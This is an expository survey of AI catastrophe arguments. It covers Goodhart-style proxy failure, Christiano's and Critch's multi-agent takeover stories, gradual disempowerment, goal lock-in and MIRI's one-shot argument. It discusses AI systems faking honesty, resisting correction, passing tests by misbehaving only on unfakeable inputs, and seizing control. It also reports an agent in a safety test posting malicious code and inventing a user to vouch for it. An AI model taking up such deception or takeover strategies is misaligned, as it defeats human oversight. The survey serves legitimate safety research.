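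Carey tested quantilizers on three small simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, so an ordinary optimiser made it lean until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the optimisers on all three tasks. Compared with a system that imitated human players, they did clearly better on the hopping task and somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied.

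*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of limit as unlikely to be worth its drawbacks, because it restricts all of an agent's planning, good and bad. It discusses another option, short-sighted training, in which developers make no adjustments based on results beyond a set time. Small risks also add up if a quantilizer acts often. If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 actions is about 63%. Reducing *q* also doesn't always bring more of what people want. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has a sufficiently heavy tail, selecting ever higher scores eventually returns the true value to the average of the original distribution.

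*Embedded Agency* compares a quantilizer to someone who picks an apple at random from a large heap containing one rotten apple, and asks where a trusted distribution comes from. People could use records of past trades for trading shares, but they would have few human examples to draw on for a task nobody has done, such as designing a new kind of reactor. People would most want a very capable system for these new tasks.

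### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Kovarik and colleagues examine a much stronger claim, which they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. In its weak version, almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. The version is weak because it doesn't specify how much optimisation that would take, or whether anyone could ever build such a system. Kovarik and colleagues don't take a position on whether it is true. They set out a representative argument for it, with four premises:

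1. People will never specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happy" and "alive" are hard to define in terms of basic physics.
2. An imperfect goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also object to much milder disruption, which might give the agent a reason to remove them first.
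4. Restrictions on what the agent may do will, by default, fail if it is powerful enough.

A robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle illustrates the fourth premise. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot without such orders, rub out the chalk, or discover some trick its makers never thought of.

They then ask what a mathematical model would need to test this argument. People must at least have tried to make the model realistic. The things that people care about must be made of simpler parts, so a model with one action called "help" and another called "harm" is too simple. The agent must be able to alter or dismantle nearly everything, and some outcomes must represent extinction. The model must also contain at least one way around restrictions: other agents who react flexibly, the ability to make copies, restrictions that are physically part of the world, or processes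 that the designers don't know about. For a rigorous proof, a team of experts must also be able to work out which strategies are close to the best.

The models in this section do well on the final requirement, but each lacks several of the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat community well-being as a single number that isn't built from people or other parts. The continuous world of Cross and colleagues is better in this respect, because its states can be arrangements of atoms and an optimiser can reach any of them. Still, nothing in it represents extinction unless someone labels the worst state that way. The language model in Kwa and colleagues' theorems only produces text and receives a score, so it has nothing to dismantle.

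The most important gap in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is that the robot has no way around its restrictions. It can't break the resource constraint or copy itself. In the version where a person updates the proxy, the person reacts to what the robot has done, but the robot can't deceive or obstruct them. The theorems therefore can't test the fourth premise or the claim that a system would resist correction.

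Kovarik and colleagues suspect that this is hard to avoid, because every condition makes a model more complicated, and a model that met all of them might be too complicated for anyone to prove much about. Experimenting with more and more powerful systems instead would be dangerous if the argument is correct. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the danger is real. They see some hope in dividing the question into parts that simpler models can handle. The theorems on incomplete proxies already do this for the step from an imperfect goal to a loss of value, although the size of that loss depends on lower bounds and error tails that nobody has measured for a real objective.

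## Many systems chasing measurable targets

The mathematical models of incomplete objectives contain one optimiser with one proxy. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that a real failure would probably involve many systems, each doing a job that somebody gave it. In the first part of his account, systems pursue measurable targets, and people slowly lose their influence over society. In the second, some systems seek influence for themselves.

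### Why measurable goals gain ground

A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because the helper can't quickly tell whether the help succeeded. Trial and error is therefore of little use, and the helper has to understand the question.

It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise the life satisfaction that people report than to help them live well. Institutions already tend to pursue the goal that is easier to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to increase the difference in how easily the two kinds of goal can be achieved, because it can search through a huge number of strategies as long as the results can be scored.

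People will therefore give AI systems proxies, and these will work well for a while. Later, companies will make most of their profit by manipulating customers and regulators. A police force that has to keep complaints down will hide its failures and intimidate people who complain. When investors want to do some good with their money, their advisers will merely convince them that they are doing it.

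At first, people notice such problems and choose better proxies or ban the worst practices. As the systems become more complicated, people can no longer work out the fixes unaided, so they hand that job to AI systems too. Those systems also learn by trial and error and need a measurable target, so a government that asks for better police oversight may get a system that is very good at producing reassuring reports.

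A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Nobody can point to the moment when things went wrong, because people do get richer for a while. Eventually, millions of systems resist attempts at large-scale reform that would lower their scores. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this to delegating the world's work to 100 billion employees. People couldn't dismiss these employees, because there would be no other way to get the work done and the employees could stop them.

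In comments below the 2019 post, Christiano said he didn't expect the systems in this first part to kill people, since developers could probably prevent that with fairly simple training. He also thought the period might be short, perhaps about a year, before a much more obvious takeover.

### Systems that seek influence

The second part can happen without a bad proxy. Developers keep whatever performs well in training, and a system that seeks influence has reason to perform well because people give more responsibility to systems that do. It may score the same as a system that only aims to do its job. If developers select systems that seem honest, they also favour systems that are good at faking honesty.

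Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He saw some hope in the gradual way training changes systems, because they might learn to do roughly the right thing before they were sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to.

As long as people could recover from a widespread failure of automated systems, an influence-seeking system would do best by being useful. Once they couldn't, a war or cyberattack might set off a series of failures in which such systems gained more by seizing control. People might also lose control without any visible disaster; generals, for example, could give an order and find that nobody carried it out.

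One commenter objected that the most influential systems would police one another because they would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. The commenter compared such a catastrophe to every world leader launching a coup on the same day, which is possible but unlikely. Another replied that something similar happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Whether AI systems would do the same depends on whether they expected to gain more from disorder than from their existing position, and Christiano's argument doesn't settle that.

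### Would the end state be uniform?

Donald Hobson argued that systems with many different targets would leave a world with only a very poor kind of variety. He was commenting on Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), which examines the first part of Christiano's story. Hobson thought that almost any easily measured goal, pursued hard enough, leads to a world nothing like the present one. A law-enforcement system could reduce crime by improving education, removing lead pollution or rewiring people's brains so that they always obeyed the law, and he saw no sharp line between these methods. In his other examples, share-trading systems would fill the universe with microscopic stock markets, and weather-forecasting systems would freeze the Earth to absolute zero, where nothing unpredictable happens. He expected a mixture of several repeated patterns if the systems cooperated,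 and people dying in the crossfire if they fought.

Clarke accepted this for systems that optimise hard for simple targets. He asked what would happen if they optimised only moderately, for measures that captured more of what people want. Hobson conceded that this would probably end well if the measures were close enough to human values, but he doubted that it could last. A definition of well-being based on the levels of certain brain chemicals near human DNA might give the right answer throughout history and in nearly every current political dispute, but could fail completely in a future with vats of brain chemicals. Moderation also lasts only if somebody stops people from building stronger systems, and an AI that could do that would itself have to be fairly strong.

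Short deadlines might keep optimisation moderate. Clarke imagines a police system that minimises the number of complaints before the end of each day. It might offer better protection to people who drop their complaints, but it would have no reason to run a long advertising campaign to persuade the public that complaining is useless. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, expected competition to remove such limits, because companies and armies have much to gain from systems that plan far ahead.

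Clarke left open how bad the final state would be, listing possibilities from slow extinction to a world much better than today's that still wastes most of what the universe offers. He thinks Christiano had a fairly mild outcome in mind, in which people keep some influence but can use only about 1% of the resources they could have had.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described in more detail how competition might displace people. In his story, software companies sell a management assistant that recommends more profitable decisions. Firms that use it make deals faster, so their competitors have to adopt it too. Eventually the software runs whole departments and sometimes replaces the chief executive. Automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to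 trade mainly with one another. Robotic manufacturers join them, and together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

People can become less important as buyers without anyone cutting them off. If people spend 100 a year, while trade among the automated firms starts at 10 a year and doubles annually, that trade will reach 10,240 after ten years. People will then account for about 1% of sales, even though they buy as much as before.

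People in the story do well at first. Workers leave with generous retirement packages and shops fill with cheap goods. The low prices make it hard to take the firms to court, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers. The firms also switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors with little to examine. By the time everybody agrees that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the firms for basic needs and the firms can defend their facilities. The firms then use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

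Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. For example, a group of friends walking to a restaurant still arrives if one of them stops to look in a window or someone else takes the lead. In a second version of the production web, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom. All three versions end in extinction. Correcting or closing one firm changes little, because competition keeps replacing slow producers with fast ones.

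One reader asked what would go wrong at a firm that really served its shareholders. Such a firm could automate just as fully, trade in the same network and give the proceeds to its owners, who want breathable air. Critch's ending therefore needs either firms whose AI doesn't serve their owners, or a problem like pollution, where each firm keeps the profit from its own output but shares the damage with everyone else. Governments already limit pollution by law, so the second case also requires them to lose that ability.

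If they did, people might die even if no system aimed to kill them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Critch wrote with David Krueger, points out that people need a very specific environment, whereas machines can work in many. If the environment keeps changing for long enough, it is likely to lose at least one condition people need to survive, even if the loss of any particular condition is unlikely. If there were 20 such conditions, each with an independent 5% chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least one would be about 64%.

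### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how governments could lose the ability to protect people just as markets stopped serving them. According to the paper, the economy, culture and the state give people much of what they want for two reasons. People deliberately steer these institutions, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the institutions need human labour. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on it.

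In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, their wages fall, and so does the spending that firms use to decide what to produce.

Harmful ideologies have so far been limited because those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going among themselves. States need productive citizens to pay taxes, and they need police officers and soldiers, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can therefore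 outlast at least part of the states' dependence on their citizens that helped create them.

Relying on one institution to correct another may not work. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their taxes, so they would keep their income but lose political power. The companies would also spend some of their growing profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion. This can all happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

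Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A family whose income doubles while food prices rise tenfold can buy a fifth as much food as before, however fast the economy is growing.

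Even in the relative case, almost all economic activity might eventually go into AI operations, such as building huge computing facilities for calculations no human understands. This would be fairly close to a uniform end state, although no single system had aimed at it. But Kulveit and colleagues don't show that economic growth would settle on one kind of activity, and AI firms could use their computers for very different things.

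### Selection without an objective

Forrest Landry's substrate-needs argument doesn't require the machines to have any objective. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts, describes it as the theory that evolutionary pressure will push self-sufficient AI towards expanding itself until the Earth is uninhabitable for biological life. The argument's supporters conclude that nobody can build a safe system of this kind, even in principle.

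*The convergent dynamic we missed* argues that machines affect their surroundings in far more ways than any control system can detect and correct, and that some of these effects help the parts that produce them last longer or multiply. The paper concludes that such effects accumulate and push the environment towards what machines need, which differs from what people need. For example, damp air corrodes metal. If one type of cooling unit happened to dry the air around it, the machines nearby would last longer and there would gradually be more of them, although nobody had designed them to dry out the planet.

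*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) shares the evolutionary view but presents prevention as more possible. It treats AI agents as more like living things than optimisers, and predicts that they will behave selfishly whether or not they intend to. It describes the task as preventing people from becoming "a second-class species".

Critics of the substrate-needs argument point out that selection requires variation, and that error-correcting codes can make copying errors in digital information arbitrarily rare. Supporters answer that machines also vary because of what happens to them in the world. That is true, but selection still takes time. A variant that starts as one machine in a million and leaves 1% more copies than the others in each generation takes about 1,400 generations to make up half the population. If engineers restored the approved design every 100 generations, the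 variant would never exceed about three in a million.

Supporters would say that engineers can't check for every effect, and that even a few missed ones would be enough. But to show that safety is impossible, they would have to prove that missed effects always build up faster than anyone can correct them, and the three steps don't prove this. One sympathetic reader found the argument valuable as a plausible scenario but thought that calling it a logical certainty weakened it.

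### From a useful measure to an uncorrectable one

Most of these arguments apply at some point in the history of a single measure, such as reported customer satisfaction. A phone company, for example, might ask every caller for a score out of 10. If 700 of 1,000 callers get their problem solved and give a 9, while the other 300 give a 3, the average is 7.2. At this stage the measure is useful, because managers read the complaints, find that many concern the same billing error, and correct it.

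The company then trains an AI system to answer calls and raise the average. The system learns to keep angry callers on hold until they hang up, so they never reach the survey. If the survey reaches 90% of satisfied callers but only 10% of the rest, the original 1,000 callers produce an average of 8.7, even though the system hasn't solved any more problems. The score is now harmful because it hides failures it used to reveal.

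Clarke describes something like this in American policing, where departments used a system called CompStat to track crime and decide on promotions. It made cities much safer at first, but later led officers to leave crimes out of the figures, which people eventually discovered. In one year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%.

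Three of the mechanisms Clarke lists could delay a correction at the phone company. If the company stops chasing the score, it may lose business to rivals with better ratings. Executives who earn bonuses from the score will lobby against regulation. Because every published figure is improving, critics have only a vague feeling that something is wrong.

Clarke thinks two further mechanisms could make the situation permanent. The first is dependence, because nobody knows how to run the service without the AI once the company has dismissed its staff and closed its training centres. The second is resistance by the AI, which may oppose any change that would lower its score, perhaps by assuring the directors that the remaining complaints come from a few unreasonable customers. At a single phone company this would be a nuisance, since customers could switch to another, but it would be a catastrophe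 if hospitals, courts and governments had all reached the same stage and people had no alternative.

### Can people and competition prevent it?

CompStat shows that people can find out when a measure has gone wrong. Some commenters on Christiano's post expected AI to make this easier by improving human reasoning. One argued that a halfway state would be unstable, because people who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly everything. This is a good reason to doubt a long, gentle decline, but it leaves open whether people would recover or lose nearly everything.

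Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that makes them better, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, fight back and sometimes reverse a trend. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they argue that it would weaken as police forces acquired AI that could predict and stop protests. Jedlička's criticism is strongest for the early years, when institutions still need people and strikes can disrupt them. He is not optimistic, however, because he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause major conflict.

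Competition could also preserve variety. One commenter imagined a patchwork in which AI systems took over the United States and China while people in Japan kept control of theirs. That would be far better than losing everything, because part of the world would still reflect human values. But competition also removes differences. If any firm that spends money on anything except production loses its market, the surviving firms will be much alike. Another commenter suggested that AI-run companies might merge into one, since they could become copies of each other and avoid the disagreements that make large human organisations inefficient.

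Many of these stories treat AI systems as a kind of corporation. Corporations have pursued profit for centuries, often harmfully, without eliminating anyone's values from the world. But they consist of people who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order, and they sell mostly to people. Their record is good evidence that pursuing a proxy can cause harm, but much weaker evidence about what would happen without those people.

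Clarke thinks the colonisation of New Zealand is a closer comparison. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and tools, partly because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars between them. Each sale could make sense for the tribe that made it, but together the sales helped the British take much of the control over the country's future. But the British had long-term aims from the start, so they resemble Christiano's influence-seeking systems more than a program that maximises a satisfaction score.

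### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano has since become much more worried. In 2019 he wrote that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In November 2026, giving the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" by late 2029. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals and running the world, and that even a president would have no more chance of stopping them than a private citizen has of stopping the US military.

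Christiano's reason resembles the one he gave in 2019. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that training rewards systems for getting high scores, which is different from helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading. His example was a British safety test in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code and then invented another user to vouch for it.

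In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano also argues that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and asks what would happen if machine learning research accelerated in the same way. Such an acceleration would leave people much less time to correct a bad measure than they had in his original story. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview from a few days after the lectures, reports his view that better grading will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

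These odds are one expert's judgement. Researchers have seen AI systems game their grading, but it is still a forecast that this behaviour will lead to AI systems overpowering governments. A takeover also need not produce a uniform world. Christiano said that many people might die if they couldn't keep their environment habitable, and that even if they survived, they would no longer decide their own future.

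## The argument that the outcome could not be undone

People have lost control of their future before and recovered it, as the occupied countries of Europe did after 1945. Anyone who says that a badly aimed optimiser would do permanent damage therefore has to explain why nobody could put things right later. Writers on the subject give four explanations, often without separating them:

- Physical loss: what people want back no longer exists, as with an extinct species or fuel that somebody has burned.
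- Active resistance: people could restore what they had, but an agent prevents them because this would interfere with its goal.
- Dependence: nobody can afford to switch the system off, because it provides food, power or medical care that nothing else can.
- Expansion: copies of the system have gone so far into space that nobody can catch them or call them back.

If all the system's machines on Earth stopped working tomorrow, only some of the outcome could be undone. The machines would no longer resist, and any survivors could start to rebuild. If people had depended on the machines, the stoppage would itself be a disaster, though survivors might relearn farming and medicine over a few generations. Extinct species would stay extinct, and distant probes would carry on as before.

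The paperclip story combines resistance, physical loss and expansion. Yudkowsky's galaxies of smiles and cheesecake require expansion to reach that scale. Bostrom's false utopia could become irreversible through resistance or dependence alone. The phone company's satisfaction score becomes hard to correct mainly through dependence, and Critch's production web goes from dependence to extinction.

Expansion into space adds less to the argument than it seems to at short range. If a probe leaves at half the speed of light and people change their minds ten years later, a radio message sent then will reach it in another ten years. The probe is beyond recall only if it ignores the message, which is another case of resistance. Distance matters more for other galaxies, because a message to Andromeda, the nearest large one, takes about 2.5 million years.

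### Preserving a goal for millions of years

The most detailed case for permanence is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build one.

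Lock-in here means a sharp drop in uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future. Human extinction is one example. Another is many independent groups leaving for different stars, after which nobody can coordinate them. This would make their division permanent, so lock-in does not require the world to become uniform.

History seems to count against the claim that a regime could last forever, since Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Forethought replies that regimes have fallen through invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and revolt, and that a world government run by loyal AI systems could avoid all four. It would have no foreign enemies, its officials wouldn't age, and its soldiers wouldn't change sides.

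Such an institution needs a record of its goal. A rule about paperclips is short enough to write down in full, but a goal like preserving democracy raises questions that its founders can't foresee. The Bible, for example, doesn't contain enough for anyone to work out what its writers would have thought about modern technology. Forethought suggests storing whole minds, either emulations of human brains or AI systems that have discussed hard cases with the founders at length. Later officials could start one up and ask it about new cases.

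The record also has to survive small hardware faults. Suppose the institution keeps three copies of each bit, compares them once a day and corrects any copy that the other two outvote. If each copy fails independently with probability *p* = 10⁻⁶ between repairs, the vote goes wrong only when at least two fail, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 3 × 10⁻¹². Without repairs, each copy would have a 63% chance of having failed after a million days, or about 2,700 years, and voting would be useless.

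Three copies are too few to protect a whole mind. If the mind takes up a trillion bits, about three majority votes will go wrong every day. With eleven copies, the chance of even one wrong vote in a million years is less than one in a trillion. More efficient error-correcting codes need much less extra storage, and similar methods can protect calculations as well as stored data.

These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but a meteorite that hits the computer could destroy them all. The institution should therefore keep copies in many places and replace any it loses, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could wipe out the record. Shared software is a harder problem, because adding copies doesn't help if they all receive the same faulty update. If an update has a one in a billion chance each day of corrupting every copy, that is over 300 times the chance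 of a wrong vote among three copies of a bit.

AI systems would also have to act on the goal. Forethought assumes that people could eventually build systems that are loyal to an intended goal. It thinks a dominant institution would find this easier than today's companies do, because human-level systems would be enough and no competitor would be rushing it. The institution could test copies of each system in simulated crises, inspect their internal workings and often reset them to an earlier state. A disloyal system might still pass every test by misbehaving only when it saw something testers can't fake, such as the factors of a huge number that nobody knows how to factorise. Forethought suggests supervising systems closely whenever such an input appears, or inspecting their internal workings to find any plan to misbehave.

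Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Forethought cites an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. At that rate, a civilisation would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Machines should do better, because they don't catch diseases and could use nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked the Sun. The Sun will probably destroy the Earth in 7 to 8 billion years, but by then the machines could have moved to other solar systems.

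The remaining threats are human opponents and disloyal machines. The institution could assign one loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, about seven times world economic output. Forethought expects computing to become far cheaper and the world far richer. It also suggests that much less surveillance might be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building powerful weapons or escaping into space. Forethought is mainly uncertain about cyberattacks, and it makes an exception for aliens, who might be stronger than the institution.

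The argument about opponents assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. It gives good reason to think such power could last, but no reason to expect anyone to gain it. Forethought also leaves open whether an AI that had seized power against people's wishes could make itself equally stable. Such an AI could store its goal just as safely, but whenever it built a more capable successor, it would face the problem of getting that successor to share the goal.

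### Why a perfectly stored goal could still drift

Forethought considers its arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but is less sure about loyalty. Error correction ensures that a computer keeps its data and runs its programs correctly. An AI system that acts in the world also has to learn, and learning can change its goals even if every calculation is correct.

The interpretation of a goal can shift too. Suppose an institution has to preserve democracy, and people later find a way to copy their minds. A politician makes a million copies of herself, and each one asks for a vote. The stored goal hasn't changed, but it doesn't settle whether the copies should get votes. Two judges could give opposite answers, and each could sincerely claim to follow the founders.

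Forethought describes three signs that a system's values have drifted. Its aims may plainly contradict the original statement of the goal. An earlier version of the system may reject its conclusions when given a fair summary of them. Or its verdict may depend on something that ought to be irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. The institution could therefore run many fresh copies of the original judge, give them the evidence in different orders and take a vote.

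Voting works well against random mistakes. If eleven judges are each independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 3 cases out of 10,000. But copies of one mind are likely to find the same bad argument convincing. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, just like a single judge.

An institution that feared drift above all else could refuse to think about troublesome questions, or halt philosophy and even technology. Forethought is especially confident that a civilisation could last for millions of years on Earth in this way. But a stagnant civilisation might never learn to leave the planet, and a maximiser that stopped improving its methods would give up much of what it wanted.

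Some of the best objections come from Forethought itself, which admits that it has no argument that rules out every source of drift. It also considers that all institutions that reflect seriously might end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they started with, so that only those that refused to reflect could preserve very different goals. It contrasts its own view of space with that of the economist Robin Hanson, who has described a colonisation in which settlers vary and selection acts on the differences. Frequent resets would remove much of this variation, but they are harder to enforce on colonies thousands of light years apart.

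Drift is a smaller problem for a system with a separate, explicit goal than for one whose values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be. Even if the system's goal did drift, that would be little comfort to people, because the change would not in itself bring anyone back to life.

### Only one chance

Developers usually improve AI systems by letting them fail and correcting the faults. MIRI argues that this won't work for superintelligence, because some of the mistakes would kill everyone. Developers would have to solve many problems "on the first critical try", with little time and no experience of the same problems in weaker systems.

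In MIRI's argument, developers can run any number of experiments, but only while AI is too weak to kill people or resist correction. Their methods then have to work once one or more systems could do so if they preferred to. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes the book's online resources, which call these two periods "Before" and "After".

MIRI compares testing whether an AI system would seize power to giving someone power in a board game to find out whether they would abuse real power. The player knows that you are watching and has nothing to gain by misbehaving. Good behaviour in such tests is evidence of safety only if a dangerous system would sometimes fail them. Suppose developers put the chance that a system would seize power if it could at 20%. If a dangerous system would pass every test because it knows that an attempt would fail, a thousand clean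 tests leave the estimate at 20%. If each test has an independent 1% chance of exposing a dangerous system, the same results lower the estimate to about 1 in 90,000.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with space probes. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.) NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth. In 1982, after six years on Mars, the lander received an update intended to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including one to fix the mistake. A plan to correct an AI system after release could fail in the same way if the fault affected the system's willingness to accept corrections.

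His second example is the Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had tests, earlier missions and an excellent knowledge of physics, but no test on Earth fully reproduced those months in space. Yudkowsky argues that the difference between a safe laboratory and a world containing superintelligence is much larger, and that developers understand their systems much less well.

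He also answers people who say there will be many attempts. France fought many battles in 1940 and could have survived losing any one of them, but it had only one chance to prepare for the invasion as a whole.

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith accepts much of this but thinks the phrase can mislead. Drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because it almost certainly doesn't. People couldn't learn from extinction, whatever caused it, but that doesn't make any of the possible causes likely. People can still learn from smaller failures, such as catching an AI in a failed attempt to take over. Engineers also sometimes succeed on the first try, as with the Moon landing, after enough practice in similar but safer conditions.

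The disagreement is therefore about how much we can learn from the safe cases. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post made this point and added that the post doesn't establish how much. The criticism is fair, because the space probes show that careful engineers can miss a fatal fault, but not how often AI developers would miss one.

Carlsmith also asks whether there has to be a moment when AI could take over. He thinks people should try to ensure that no single system ever could, by spreading power widely and keeping defences strong. This will probably require using some AI systems to guard against others, and all of them together might be able to overpower people. Preventing them from communicating privately would help, at least until they became far more intelligent than people.

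Even without communicating, many systems might seek power at about the same time, as in the second part of Christiano's story. The danger is smaller if their attempts are spread out. If one AI escaped onto servers abroad and another did so six months later, people would have time to deal with the first before the second escaped. Yudkowsky replies to all such plans that they may make failure less likely, but people still get no second chance if the whole arrangement fails.

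### Gradual deployment and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have many chances to correct mistakes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

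This reply is strong against a machine that takes its instructions too literally, but weaker against one that understands what people want and behaves well until it no longer has to. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that AI can also help to detect it, and that developers have an advantage over the system because they can examine its internal workings. As with the thousand clean tests, repeating these checks helps only if they have some chance of exposing a deceptive system.

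Warning signs may also come from impatient systems. The commenter who quoted the "Before" and "After" passage suggested that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway because it expected stronger rivals soon, and that its failure would alert everyone. The commenter added that a system with a 95% chance of success would still be in a new situation, so people would have to draw the right lessons from the failed attempt.

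Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements later resolved the question. Astronomers could make those measurements years before any impact, but MIRI claims that the decisive observation about a superintelligence comes only when it has the power to do harm.

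Self-driving cars are evidence that markets and regulators can reward caution. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Social media turned out worse, partly because it is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They exclude military AI from their analysis, although military power is central to Forethought's argument.

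Their main proposal is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from failures that nobody has predicted. For instance, they recommend countering fraudulent emails with better filters and safer browsers, which help whether a person or an AI wrote the message. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that they should also have stressed the value of resilience against diffuse risks. Dependence on AI is one such risk. A hospital that still trained its staff to work without AI could switch off a faulty system and keep treating patients. Resilience would help less against a system that had already overpowered the people who were supposed to respond.

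Some kinds of resilience could also make a superintelligence harder to control. Making powerful models widely available lets more people defend themselves and prevents a few companies from holding all the power, but nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and still cautiously recommend such measures. Gradual deployment also helps only if people use the chances it gives them to correct mistakes. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government's investment in resilience has been underwhelming.

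### Measuring irreversibility

Some researchers have tried to make agents avoid irreversible actions. They reduce the agent's reward when it disturbs the world, so that it does so only when the task is worth the disturbance. A robot should walk around a vase when crossing a room, but still break eggs when making an omelette.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base the penalty on which states of the world the agent can still get to. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

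Reach(*x*; *y*) = max E[γ^*N*],

where *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y*, the maximum is over the agent's possible policies, and γ is a discount rate of at most 1. If γ = 1, this is simply the highest probability of ever getting from *x* to *y*. Relative reachability then compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *b*, in which the agent did nothing:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/*n*) × Σ max(Reach(*b*; *y*) − Reach(*s*; *y*), 0),

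where the sum is over all *n* states *y*. In words, it is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't cancel losses. The agent receives its task reward minus β × *d*, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

A room with two vases, each either whole or broken, has four possible states. With γ = 1, an agent that does nothing can reach all four. If it breaks one vase it can reach only two, so *d* = 0.5, and if it breaks both it can reach only one, so *d* = 0.75. A simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline is 1 in both cases, so it would give an agent that had broken one vase no reason to spare the other.

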